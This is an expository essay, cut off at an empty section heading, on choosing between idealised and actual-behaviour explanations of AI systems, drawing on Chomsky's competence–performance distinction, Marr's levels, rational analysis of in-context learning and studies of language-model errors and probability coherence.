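# Choosing a level of explanation for AI systems: idealised competence or actual behaviour

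## Competence, performance and levels of explanation

An explanation of an AI system can describe what the system would do if it performed its task perfectly, or what it actually does, including its mistakes. Idealised explanations tend to be short and general but partly false. Explanations of actual behaviour are accurate but long, and they may not hold for cases nobody has examined. Linguists, psychologists and philosophers of science argued over this choice long before there were AI systems that needed explaining. It now matters in practice because the most capable AI systems are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data, so nobody can find the rule they follow by reading a program.

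In an invented example, a network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and returns a third, which should be their sum. There are 10,000 such pairs, counting 47 + 58 and 58 + 47 separately, and the network is right on 9,700 of them. All 300 mistakes are on sums where the ones column carries into the tens. For 47 + 58, the network returns 95, the answer you get if you leave out the carried 1.

The description "it adds" is short, but it is wrong for 300 of the 10,000 pairs. It does predict an answer for 100 + 7 if someone widens the network to take larger numbers. A table of all 10,000 answers is never wrong but explains little, because it has no entry for 100 + 7 and doesn't show why the network gets 47 + 58 wrong and 46 + 53 right. "It adds, but slips on certain carries" falls between the two. The ones column carries in 4,500 of the pairs, and the network gets fourteen out of every fifteen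 of those right, so this account predicts no particular mistake until someone specifies which carries fail. If that specification is only a list of 300 pairs, it repeats part of the table.

### Why linguists set slips aside

The best-known defence of idealised explanation comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language on actual occasions. He held that linguistic theory describes an ideal speaker-listener who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by memory limits, distractions and errors. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so the linguist treats it as evidence about the underlying rules rather than describing it for its own sake. Applied to machines, competence is the ability or rule that an explanation attributes to a system,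 apart from the conditions of its use, and performance is what the system does, including its errors.

Some of the mistakes people make with language are better explained by limits on memory than by rules of grammar. Most people stumble over "The letter that the clerk that the mayor hired lost has turned up," yet it applies the ordinary rule for relative clauses twice and breaks no other rule. Chomsky argued that linguists cannot exclude such sentences by adding an exception to a particular rule, because the trouble comes from the way the rules combine. A listener with a finite memory can follow a sentence of any length if it keeps branching in one direction ("the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat"), but clauses nested inside clauses soon exceed what the listener can hold. The sentence about the letter is therefore grammatical, which is a matter of competence, even though limits on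 performance make it unacceptable.

This division of labour makes the grammar simpler but requires a separate claim about memory, which needs its own evidence. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, point out that without such evidence a theorist can invoke performance limits to save a favoured theory from any awkward result, and that researchers rarely supply it even for humans.

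The slips that a grammar leaves out are still useful evidence about how people process language. Chomsky observed that nesting seems hardest when a phrase sits inside another of the same type, as in the sentence about the clerk. A finite memory alone does not predict this. If the observation is right, the listener's memory may be organised with one procedure for each type of phrase, and the listener may have difficulty starting a procedure that is still running.

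Chomsky also insisted that a grammar assigns structures to sentences and is not a model of a speaker. It doesn't specify the steps people take to produce or understand those sentences. Similarly, saying that the network adds doesn't specify the steps it takes to compute a sum.

### Marr's cash register

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) separated the questions that such an account leaves open from those it answers, using a supermarket cash register. At the top level is the task: what the machine computes, and why that is the right thing to compute. The register adds, and the reason lies in what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order of the goods should make no difference. Paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. These conditions, Marr noted, define addition mathematically,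 so a machine that multiplied the prices would be the wrong machine. (Rational analysis, which explains behaviour as the best solution to a task given the data and the limits on computation, builds on this level.)

The second level is the algorithm and the way the machine represents numbers. A register may use decimal digits, add the ones first and carry when the sum exceeds 9. The third level is the physical realisation, in gears or transistors. Many algorithms can perform the same task, and the same algorithm can run on very different hardware. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register, and Marr cites a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, that plays noughts and crosses using an algorithm many people had programmed on ordinary computers. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies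 the same scheme to AI: the task is what training optimises the system to do, the algorithm is the procedure the system has learned, and the physical level is the network's units and connections.

An account at any of Marr's three levels can include a system's faults or leave them out, so the levels don't match the distinction between competence and performance. Marr came close to placing competence at the top level and performance below it. He called Chomsky's theory a theory of the task, and said the split between what and how was "roughly" the split between competence and performance. That approximation is not good enough for explaining a network. The carrying method taught in schools, for example, is an algorithm, but also an ideal that pupils and networks fall short of.

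| Level | The adder described ideally | The adder described with its faults |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Returns the sum of the two numbers | Returns the sum on 9,700 pairs and something else on 300 |
| Algorithm | Adds the ones, carries if they reach ten, adds the tens | Follows the same steps, but sometimes loses the carry |
| Physical realisation | Certain units switch on whenever the ones digits reach ten | The same units respond too weakly to some pairs of digits |

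The lower two rows are guesses about the invented network, and other guesses would also fit its answers. Choosing a level of explanation means deciding what to describe (task, algorithm or parts) and how much of the untidy behaviour to include.

The decisions do bear on each other, because faults are often the best clue to the algorithm. Marr observed that different algorithms for the same task tend to fail in quite different ways when pushed to their limits. After experiments on human vision, Marr and Tomaso Poggio concluded that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, but they kept their theory of the task. The description "It adds" leaves out the adder's mistakes, which offer a similar clue because they cluster where decimal digits carry. A network that handled numbers in binary would carry in different places (5 + 1 needs a carry in binary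 but not in decimal), so we would expect its mistakes to cluster there instead.

### Idealisation, abstraction and approximation

"It adds" is false for 300 pairs of numbers, as anyone who has tested the network knows. A deliberate falsehood that helps bring out what matters is an idealisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a model of motion on an ice rink that treats the ice as frictionless, although real ice has some friction. An abstraction only leaves things out. A model that gives the positions of the planets over time and nothing else about them contains no falsehood, and neither does the remark that the adder turns two numbers into one. Not all philosophers use the words this way. Some allow that an abstraction can be false when it neglects a factor that makes a causal difference, and Roman Frigg concludes that idealisation has no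 unified definition. It is still useful to know whether an explanation contains falsehoods or only omissions, because "it adds" could mislead someone about the network's answer for 47 and 58, while an omission would not.

Approximation is a third thing, and Norton (2011), in *Approximation and Idealization*, separates it from idealisation with a falling body. In air or another weakly resisting medium the body's speed *v* obeys d*v*/d*t* = *g* − *kv*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *k* measures the friction. A body that starts from rest then has the speed

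*v*(*t*) = *gt* − *gkt*²/2 + *gk*²*t*³/6 − …

When *k* is small, the first term alone, *v* = *gt*, is nearly right for the early part of the fall. It is then an approximation, an inexact description of the real body. An imaginary body that falls in a vacuum obeys *v* = *gt* exactly, and when it is used to stand in for the real one, it is an idealisation in Norton's sense.

The second system also has other properties, which may not match those of the first. Norton remarks that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block when we study how the block stacks, but not when we study how it floats. Sometimes no suitable second system exists. An exponential law describes a colony of bacteria more accurately as the colony grows, but a colony of infinitely many bacteria does not grow in any sense that the law could express.

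The statement that a network "adds" can be an approximation or an idealisation. As an approximation, it means that the network's answers are nearly always the correct sums. As an idealisation, it replaces the network with a perfect adding machine, which gives the same answer for 58 + 47 as for 47 + 58. The actual network might well get one order right and the other wrong. The idealisation yields more predictions than the approximation, but each of them needs to be checked.

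Physicists can often correct an idealisation gradually, for example by adding friction once they understand the simple case. Similarly, we can correct "the network adds" to "the network adds, but makes mistakes on certain carries". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a dispute over idealisations that nobody can remove without dismantling the whole model, so some idealised accounts of networks may not be correctable in this way.

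### What is inside a neural network

Everything so far also applies to people and cash registers, but neural networks differ from them in how they are made and in how much of their inner workings researchers can examine.

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. In the basic design, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the outcome to the next layer. The weights stay the same once training is over, while the values the units produce, called activations, change with every input. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) lists what the designers decide in advance, including the number of layers and units, the connections between them, and a training objective, which scores how wrong the network's outputs are. An automated procedure then adjusts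 the weights, of which there may be billions, to lower that score.

The adder's objective would penalise wrong sums and contain nothing about columns or carrying. If the network carries, that is because training happened to produce weights that work that way. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained primarily to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) that follows a given stretch of text. Their designers did not write the procedures for any arithmetic or translation the models can do.

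A researcher who holds the weights can, however, read every internal value while the adder works on 47 + 58, set one of them to zero or overwrite it with its value from a different sum, and see whether the answer changes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of the mechanisms inside networks), Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress how unusual this access is compared with what brain scientists have. Ku and colleagues note that companies keep the weights of many leading systems private, so outsiders can study only how those systems behave.

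Complete access to a system does not by itself explain it. One could write out a language model in full as a single enormous mathematical function, but Millière and Buckner argue that this description on its own would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. A printout of the adder's weights has the same defect as the table of its answers. It is exact, but it doesn't help a reader understand the adder.

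### The same answers by different steps

Researchers with access to a system's internals can assess an explanation in two ways. Behavioural fidelity is how often the explanation gives the same output as the system, which is 97 per cent of the time for "It adds" and 100 per cent for the table. Internal fidelity is how well the explanation's steps match the system's. Much of the literature calls both "faithfulness", which invites confusion because either can be high while the other is low. The table matches every answer, but it misdescribes how the adder works unless the network has memorised its sums. School carrying gets 300 answers wrong, but it may still be the closest available description of the steps.

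Researchers meet this problem when they replace part of a network with a transcoder, a substitute trained to do the same job with fewer active parts so that people can read it more easily. The substitute may do the job in a different way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting, where many different algorithms produce the same sorted list. A 2026 conference paper, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrates the problem in a small logical model known to compute its output in several steps, each depending on the one before. The transcoders could replace these steps with a sum of single steps and still match the model's behaviour. In the adder, the equivalent would be an account in which the tens digit comes straight from the inputs, with no carry in between. A toy model shows that this can happen, but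 not how often it happens in large networks.

The mismatch matters partly because explanations must also cover untested inputs. Barez and colleagues note that two models can behave identically while one uses a robust computation and the other a brittle shortcut, and the difference may stay hidden until conditions change. Researchers intervene on the models' internals to tell such cases apart. The formal standard is causal abstraction, which holds between a simple causal model and a complex one when matching interventions on them have matching effects.

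The table matches the network's behaviour most closely, and "It adds" is the shortest account. Description length measures both fidelity and brevity in bits, because it counts a statement together with its exceptions, but the total can be the same whether or not the network carries digits. The choice of account also depends on who is asking. An engineer repairing the adder needs to know where the carry goes missing, while a shopkeeper may need only a warning to check certain sums. This leaves open what would justify choosing one of the three accounts of the adder over the other two.

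## Explaining a system by the best solution to its task

One argument for accepting "It adds" as an account of the adder, despite its 300 mistakes, is that training penalised wrong sums, so correct addition is a sensible first guess at what the network learned. Rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson set out in 1990, builds on this kind of reasoning. Investigators first work out what an ideal solver would do, then look for where the real system departs from it.

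*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) translates Anderson's scheme into machine-learning terms. The solver's goal becomes the training task, its environment becomes the training data, and its computational limits become those of the network's architecture.

### Two urns

Suppose an engineer trains a network on sequences of red and blue balls. For each sequence, a fair coin selects one of two urns, and the balls are drawn from it with replacement. The probability of drawing red is 0.8 for the first urn and 0.2 for the second. The network receives red, red, blue and has to give the probability that the next ball is red.

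Given this task and data, Bayes' rule supplies the best answer. It multiplies each urn's initial probability (the prior) by the chance that the urn would produce the balls drawn so far, then rescales the results to sum to 1 (the posterior). The chance of drawing red, red, blue is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 from the first urn and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 from the second. With equal priors, the first urn is therefore four times as likely as the second, so the posterior is 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The probability of another red is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

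Limits on computation change the answer. Two urns are easy to store, but a network trained on thousands of them may lack the capacity or training time to store them all. A solver that needs less of both stores no particular urn and treats every proportion of red as equally likely in advance. It predicts best by adding one to the count of each colour, which gives (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.60.

If the network answers 0.68, it behaves as if it had memorised the urns, and if it answers 0.60, as if it had learned a general rule for urns. An even mixture of the two would give 0.64, which matches neither ideal. This deviation is only weak evidence about the algorithm, because a solver whose prior favours lopsided urns, and which therefore adds 2/7 to each count instead of 1, also gives 0.64. Longer sequences can distinguish these explanations. After ten reds in a row, the even mixture gives about 0.86,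 because neither stored urn yields red more than 80 per cent of the time, while the solver that favours lopsided urns gives 0.97.

### Traces of next-word prediction

Ku and colleagues think this method suits AI systems unusually well because engineers write down a network's training objective, whereas biologists and psychologists have to infer which problems shaped an animal or a mind. The analysis can therefore start from an objective people understand and use it to explain behaviour they don't.

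The advantage shrinks for a finished chatbot, because its developers train it further after next-word prediction and its users give it tasks such as ciphers and sums. McCoy and colleagues left the later training out of their 2023 analysis because they conjectured that next-word prediction, which lasts much longer, does more to shape a model. They expected trouble wherever the task in use differs from the task in training, much as humans get back pain from walking upright on a body plan that evolved for four legs.

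In particular, they predicted that language models would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. Bayes' rule shows why one might expect this. The probability of an answer given a prompt is proportional to the probability of the prompt given the answer, multiplied by how common the answer is in general. If a network could decode a cipher exactly, the first factor would rule out every answer but one, and the second would not affect the result. A network that decodes the cipher imprecisely leaves several answers possible, and then it tends to choose the more common text. So the prediction depends on assuming that the network's computation is limited, as well as on its known objective.

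Experiments on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, confirmed this. The counting figures below come from Ku and colleagues, and the others come from McCoy and colleagues.

| Task | Accuracy in the commoner case | Accuracy in the rarer case |
|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 97% when there are 30 | 17% when there are 29 |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% when the result is a likely sentence | 53% when it is an unlikely one |
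| Decoding a shift cipher | 51% when the message is a likely sentence | 13% when it is an unlikely word sequence |
| Translating into Pig Latin | 42% for the most common variant | 23% for a rare variant |

A system's wrong answers can also suggest how it does a task. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and a shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence in a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Someone who made mistakes while shifting letters one by one would produce misspelt words. A fluent sentence with the wrong meaning suggests a process that fills in plausible text when decoding fails.

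The same group repeated some of the tests on o1, a model that OpenAI had optimised for step-by-step reasoning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show…* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1 did far better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely. The gap between common and rare versions of a task had largely closed, but it reopened when the researchers made the task harder, for example by asking for lists in reverse alphabetical order in which every word began with the letter i. o1 formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but it generated far more text before answering when it had to use the second letters, the rarer task.

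Accuracy figures like these date quickly, and models released since o1 are much stronger, but the predicted pattern could still hold. On any task hard enough to cause errors or extra work, a model first trained to predict the next word should have more trouble with unlikely answers than with likely ones.

An explanation can also treat a system as a slightly faulty version of an ideal one. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), a paper on the network design behind today's language models, starts from a hypothetical network that solves a deterministic task perfectly and then changes its parameters slightly. In the resulting formula, accuracy stays high until the task reaches a certain complexity and then falls fast. The paper traces this pattern to one of its simplifying assumptions. Complexity alone would not explain the counting result, since counting 29 letters is no harder than counting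 30.

### Probability judgments that should agree

Instead of specifying a best answer, theorists can sometimes state rules that any ideal solver would obey, as Marr did for the cash register. For example, the probabilities of rain and no rain must sum to 1. Decision theory has similar axioms for choices, which belong with explanations that treat a system as an agent with goals.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 about 24 pairs of future events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One of them is

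*P*(A) + *P*(B and not A) − *P*(A or B) = 0.

The sums were close to zero when they had equal numbers of plus and minus signs, and rose above zero as plus signs came to outnumber minus signs. Human answers show the same pattern. Larger models' sums were closer to zero, but none of the models was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths read this pattern as a clue to the algorithm. Suppose a solver imagines *N* cases, counts how often the event happens in them, and then blends in a prior worth β extra cases on each side. If θ is the solver's underlying probability for the event, its average judgment is

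(*N*θ + β)/(*N* + 2β),

which pulls every answer towards one half. With *N* = 8 and β = 1 the judgment is 0.8θ + 0.1. The constant 0.1 enters the sum above twice with a plus and once with a minus, so the total is 0.1 instead of zero, even though the underlying probabilities are perfectly coherent. The trouble is that a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts each imagined case, predicts the same pattern. Zhu and Griffiths prefer their explanation because other work links next-word prediction to Bayesian inference, and they accept that the models' answers don't decide between the two.

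Recent models pass the simplest tests more often. *OptimismBench* (2026) checked whether models ever rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never made this error in English, and Mistral Large made it in 10 per cent of cases. A second test checked whether judgments rise or fall consistently as the "dose" of some factor grows. All five models' judgments moved in the wrong direction in 28 to 33 per cent of cases. This test is a less clean measure of coherence, since its requirement arguably depends on facts about the world as well as on probability theory.

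Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models a harder problem. A model might have to judge a claim reported by a news source, with only the source's track record to show whether it is careful or careless. Potash asked for the probability of the claim directly. In separate conversations, he asked how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the claim would be if the source were careful or if it were careless. These later answers can be combined using the law of total probability to calculate what the direct answer should be. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Other models had larger differences, mostly on questions that described the evidence in words or joined several claims together.

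Potash asked the same question in three wordings, which made it possible to separate unsteady answers from inconsistent ones. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average. Most of GLM's gap came from changes of wording and would shrink with averaging over several attempts, but Gemini's remained whatever the wording. Where Gemini was inconsistent, its direct answer tended to be further from the truth, while DeepSeek V4-Pro's errors came more from the separate pieces, especially the estimate of the hidden fact. A single human-like bias would not produce this variety, so Zhu and Griffiths's explanation for models of the GPT-4 period may not apply to these models.

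These tests also assume a particular task. Probability theory is the ideal for someone whose job is to judge probabilities. People's stated probabilities break the axioms, so a perfect predictor of human writing would break them as well. The same incoherent answer can therefore be an error under one description of the task and correct behaviour under another. (Whether a real error shows a missing ability or a failed performance is a further matter.)

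### Memorising and generalising

The most complete rational analysis of a network concerns in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) trained small transformers on three artificial problems whose best solutions they could derive exactly.

One was the urn problem, with 8 or more kinds of ball. Another was linear regression, in which the network saw a series of inputs, each with a noisy output from the same hidden linear formula, and had to predict the output for the next input. The last was classification, in which the network saw labelled noisy items and then had to label a new noisy copy of one of them. For each problem, the researchers drew a fixed set of *D* tasks (urns, formulas or labelled items) from a broad distribution and trained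 the network only on those, with *D* ranging from 4 to 4,096.

Two ideal predictors follow from this set-up, and both apply Bayes' rule. The memorising predictor M considers only the *D* tasks seen in training. After a sequence *s*, it gives the next item *x* the probability

M(*x* | *s*) = Σ *p*(*w* | *s*) *f*(*x* | *w*, *s*),

where *w* stands for a task, *p*(*w* | *s*) is the posterior probability of that task given the sequence, and *f* is the chance of *x* if *w* is the right task. The generalising predictor G considers every task that the broad distribution could have produced, so an integral replaces the sum:

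G(*x* | *s*) = ∫ *p*(*w* | *s*) *f*(*x* | *w*, *s*) d*w*.

In the two-urn example, M gave 0.68 and G gave 0.60. For linear regression, G is ridge regression, a standard statistical method. For classification, G copies the label of the best-matching item in the prompt, while M outputs the label learned in training without using the prompt.

The networks moved between these two ideals. With few tasks they behaved like M, and with many tasks like G. In between, they resembled G early in training and M later on, which puzzled researchers because it means that a network can lose an ability to handle new tasks simply by training for longer. Wurgaft and colleagues explain the movement by modelling the network's output as a mixture,

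*h*(*x* | *s*) = σ(η) M(*x* | *s*) + (1 − σ(η)) G(*x* | *s*),

where σ(η) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶯ) turns any number η into a weight between 0 and 1. They treat training itself as a Bayesian choice between the two predictors, and η is the logarithm of the odds in favour of M after *N* steps of training:

η = γ*N*¹⁻ᵅ Δ*L* − (*K*(M)ᵝ − *K*(G)ᵝ) ln 2.

The first term is the evidence, where Δ*L* is the amount by which M beats G in predicting the training data, and its influence grows with training. The second term is a penalty for complexity, where *K* measures the length of the description each predictor needs. M's description is longer because it has to list every task. Early in training the penalty dominates and the network generalises, but later the evidence outweighs the penalty and the network memorises. For the network that gives 0.64 for the next red ball, the two terms cancel, so η = 0 and each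 predictor gets half the weight.

The three free parameters represent the limits on computation. α reflects how inefficiently a network learns from additional data, β reflects how heavily the network's design penalises complexity, and γ sets the scale of the evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated *K* by compressing the code and stored data for each predictor. They fitted the parameters to 80 per cent of the combinations of *N* and *D* and kept the rest for testing. One set of three parameters covered eleven training runs, including all their intermediate stages. An earlier method, which fitted a separate mixing weight for every combination, would often have needed more than 900 weights.

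The formula matched the networks' predictions closely. Across the variations the researchers tried, it accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in linear regression and reached a mean agreement of 0.92 in classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. The weight on M also correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with how close each network was to M rather than G, although the researchers had not fitted it to those distances.

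A good fit with three adjustable numbers is less impressive if they could have accommodated anything. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that explanations from purpose can mislead, as they have in biology, and here the researchers estimated the limits from the very behaviour they wanted to explain. The new predictions are therefore better evidence than the fit. The formula implies that the shift towards memorising slows as training goes on, and that behaviour changes abruptly near the point where η = 0. It also gives the time at which memorising overtakes generalising,

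*N*\* = [(*K*(M)ᵝ − *K*(G)ᵝ) ln 2 / (γ Δ*L*)]^(1/(1−α)).

Because the exponent is greater than 1, this training time should grow faster than the complexity penalty. If α were 0.5, doubling the penalty would quadruple the training needed. The networks followed all three predictions over most of the range. Even with many tasks, they slowly moved towards memorising. This contradicts Raventós and colleagues' earlier claim that such networks only move closer to the generalising solution.

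Here too, some networks deviated from the theory. At a constant learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the weights during training), they stopped short of the full memorisation that the theory predicts. Gradually lowering the rate brought them closer to the ideal path, but not reliably. In linear regression, it worked after 500 warm-up steps but failed after 5,000. Rational analysis identified this gap between the ideal and the network, but explaining it requires an account of how training proceeds step by step.

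### Departures from Bayes' rule

Several researchers have denied that in-context learning is Bayesian at all. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises tests by Falck and colleagues, which rest on the requirement that a Bayesian's present prediction equal the average of the predictions it expects to make later. After red, red, blue, the generalising predictor gives 0.60 for red. Another red would raise this to 0.667 and a blue would lower it to 0.50, so the average is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.60. Language models violated the requirement on artificial tasks such as generating random numbers.

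Kim and colleagues gave a Llama model with 8 billion parameters ordinary multiple-choice questions and had it answer each one repeatedly, with its earlier answers kept in its context. Its average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. They point out that settling is necessary for passing the test but doesn't guarantee it.

The mixture formula of Wurgaft and colleagues fails the same test by a small margin. It fixes the weights of M and G when training ends, whereas a thorough Bayesian would revise them with every ball. For the even mixture in the urn example, the average prediction after one more ball is 0.638 instead of 0.640. A network could therefore match the formula exactly and still count as non-Bayesian under a strict test. This matters less if the claim was meant to be approximate, and Wurgaft and colleagues do conclude that in-context learning is approximately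 Bayesian, given a preference for simplicity and inefficient use of data.

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) draws a similar conclusion about language models. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for blue, red, red as for red, red, blue, but reordering the examples in a prompt can change a language model's probabilities. The paper accepts that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction. It then measures the model's distance from the ideal by how many extra bits these violations add when someone uses the model's probabilities to encode the data.

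An opposite worry is that a match in predictions cannot establish which prior a network has learned. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) show in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that two different priors can lead to identical predictions. They recover the prior by letting the network generate long sequences from an empty prompt. A network that had memorised the two urns would produce only sequences with about 80 or 20 per cent red, while one that had generalised would produce sequences with every proportion of red. The method worked on urns, linear regression and simple chains of states. The shifts between memorising and generalising appeared again, so they are less likely to be an artefact of comparing predictions.

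All of this evidence about M and G comes from networks that are tiny by current standards, trained from scratch on problems with only two serious candidate strategies. Nobody can list the tasks in a large language model's training text, so nobody can compute either predictor for such a model. The balance between loss and complexity may well operate there too, but the near-perfect fit has been shown only for the small networks.

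### Whether the ideal hides an algorithm

Rational analysis is supposed to describe the task and leave the algorithm open. Psycholinguists have said that surprisal theory does this. The theory holds that a word takes longer to read the less probable it is in context. Many of them take the probabilities from whichever language model best fits human reading times, and treat the models as interchangeable. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) object that researchers who choose a model this way are also choosing an algorithm without saying so.

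One study compared three small models, Pythia, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, by converting the values at each layer into guesses about the next word. The final probabilities from Pythia and GPT-2 correlated at 0.92, but the models reached them in very different ways. Pythia's guesses were fragments of computer code in the early layers and only gradually became words in later ones. GPT-2's guesses were mostly words from the start, while RoBERTa's began as words, became fragments in the middle layers and then became words again.

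This objection has less force against the urn analysis, because M and G come from probability theory and not from another network. It does apply to the complexity penalty, because a short Python program may still be hard for a transformer to implement. Wurgaft and colleagues ran into this problem in three of their classification experiments, where the programs for M and G compressed to about the same size but the networks clearly tended to memorise when there were few items. They multiplied the size of G's program by five to restore the fit. That correction is an assumption about which algorithms suit a transformer, and the account was meant to avoid such assumptions.

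Separating the task from the algorithm is still useful. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) apply this separation in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* to an old dispute about whether minds and machines need explicit symbolic rules, such as those of logic or grammar. Neural networks now routinely combine familiar parts in new ways, which theorists used to argue only a system containing such rules could do. For example, about 67 per cent of the sentences GPT-2 generates have a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data.

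Griffiths and colleagues conclude that rule-like behaviour is no longer good evidence of rules inside a network. The rules still belong in the explanation, because the text and code that networks learn from come from systems with grammars and logic. Anyone describing the problem a network solves has to state those rules, even if the network only approximates them with processes that contain no symbols. In the same way, the laws of addition can be the right account of the adder's task although no part of the network stands for a digit or a carry. Griffiths and colleagues expect that networks fall somewhere between implementing a traditional symbolic system and having nothing of the kind, and they call for experiments that intervene on the internal representations to find out.

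## Telling a missing ability from a failed performance

Describing the adder's 300 mistakes as slips assumes that the network can add and that something else interfered. If it has no means of handling certain carries, saying that it adds credits it with an ability it lacks, and a better idealisation would leave those carries out. The network is right on 97 per cent of pairs in either case, so its accuracy can't show which explanation is correct. Blaming the errors on something else therefore needs separate evidence, as Chomsky's appeal to memory did.

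Researchers already argue that a success may not demonstrate ability, since a student who copies the answers has shown no knowledge of the subject. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that psychologists also argue that a failure may not demonstrate a lack of ability, because an anxious student may do badly on material she knows. Researchers who study language models rarely apply this reasoning to failures. To avoid talk of knowledge, Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions.

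### Infants, apes and image classifiers

The argument for treating machines this way comes largely from developmental psychology. Babies drop toys as if they didn't know that unsupported objects fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated, the infants looked longer at the floating ones. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. He failed even though he didn't have to speak, which made it more likely that he lacked the ability.

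*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that machines should be treated the same way, because their performance is also limited by constraints of their own. For example, some image classifiers label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle" with high confidence. People would never describe it that way unprompted, but the classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from such labels, their participants agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict.

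Other differences shrank when researchers gave machines human limits. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still fool classifiers after the picture had passed through a model of the human retina. These changes added doglike features, and people who saw the pictures briefly also took the cat for a dog. Sometimes the difference came from the choice of test items. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses once the patch shrinks past a critical size. Classifiers' accuracy seemed to decline gradually, but they were tested on patches chosen through experiments on people. When the patches were chosen through experiments on classifiers, the classifiers' accuracy collapsed too.

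One failure survived this scrutiny. Nine convolutional networks, a standard design for images, could hardly judge whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, which people learn from six examples, the best network was still near chance after a million. Neither eyesight nor a restricted choice of labels could explain this, so Firestone compared these networks to Nim, while allowing that a more accommodating test might change this conclusion. Some researchers had suspected that visual reasoning requires feedback from later stages of processing to earlier ones, which these networks lack. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, concluded that such feedback might not be necessary. The failure is therefore good evidence about the networks tested, but much weaker evidence about neural networks in general.

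### Three sources of misleading failure

Millière and Rathkopf describe three ways in which a language model can fail at something it is able to do. In one, the test also requires some other ability. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, saw performance drop, and inferred that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which those models did badly unless they could run code. People also have to count, but they can look back at the alphabet.

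Counting may be an extra demand or part of the ability, depending on the system. Millière and Rathkopf propose asking whether the failure arises in the parts that produce the system's successes or in other parts. This criterion is sensible, but the system's answers alone are rarely enough to apply it.

A model may also lack the computation it needs. A transformer that has to answer immediately can perform only a limited number of sequential steps, and writing out intermediate steps lets it perform more. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can instead repeat its internal processing before it answers. One test sentence was about someone who made lamps from glow sticks in mason jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". With the same weights and question, the model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing and "glow sticks" after more rounds.

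The last source is interference between mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. The model had already learned a general method, but memorised answers still caused errors on new sums until further training removed those answers. Similarly, the invented adder could have a sound carrying mechanism that memorised answers override on 300 pairs.

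### Removing the extra demands

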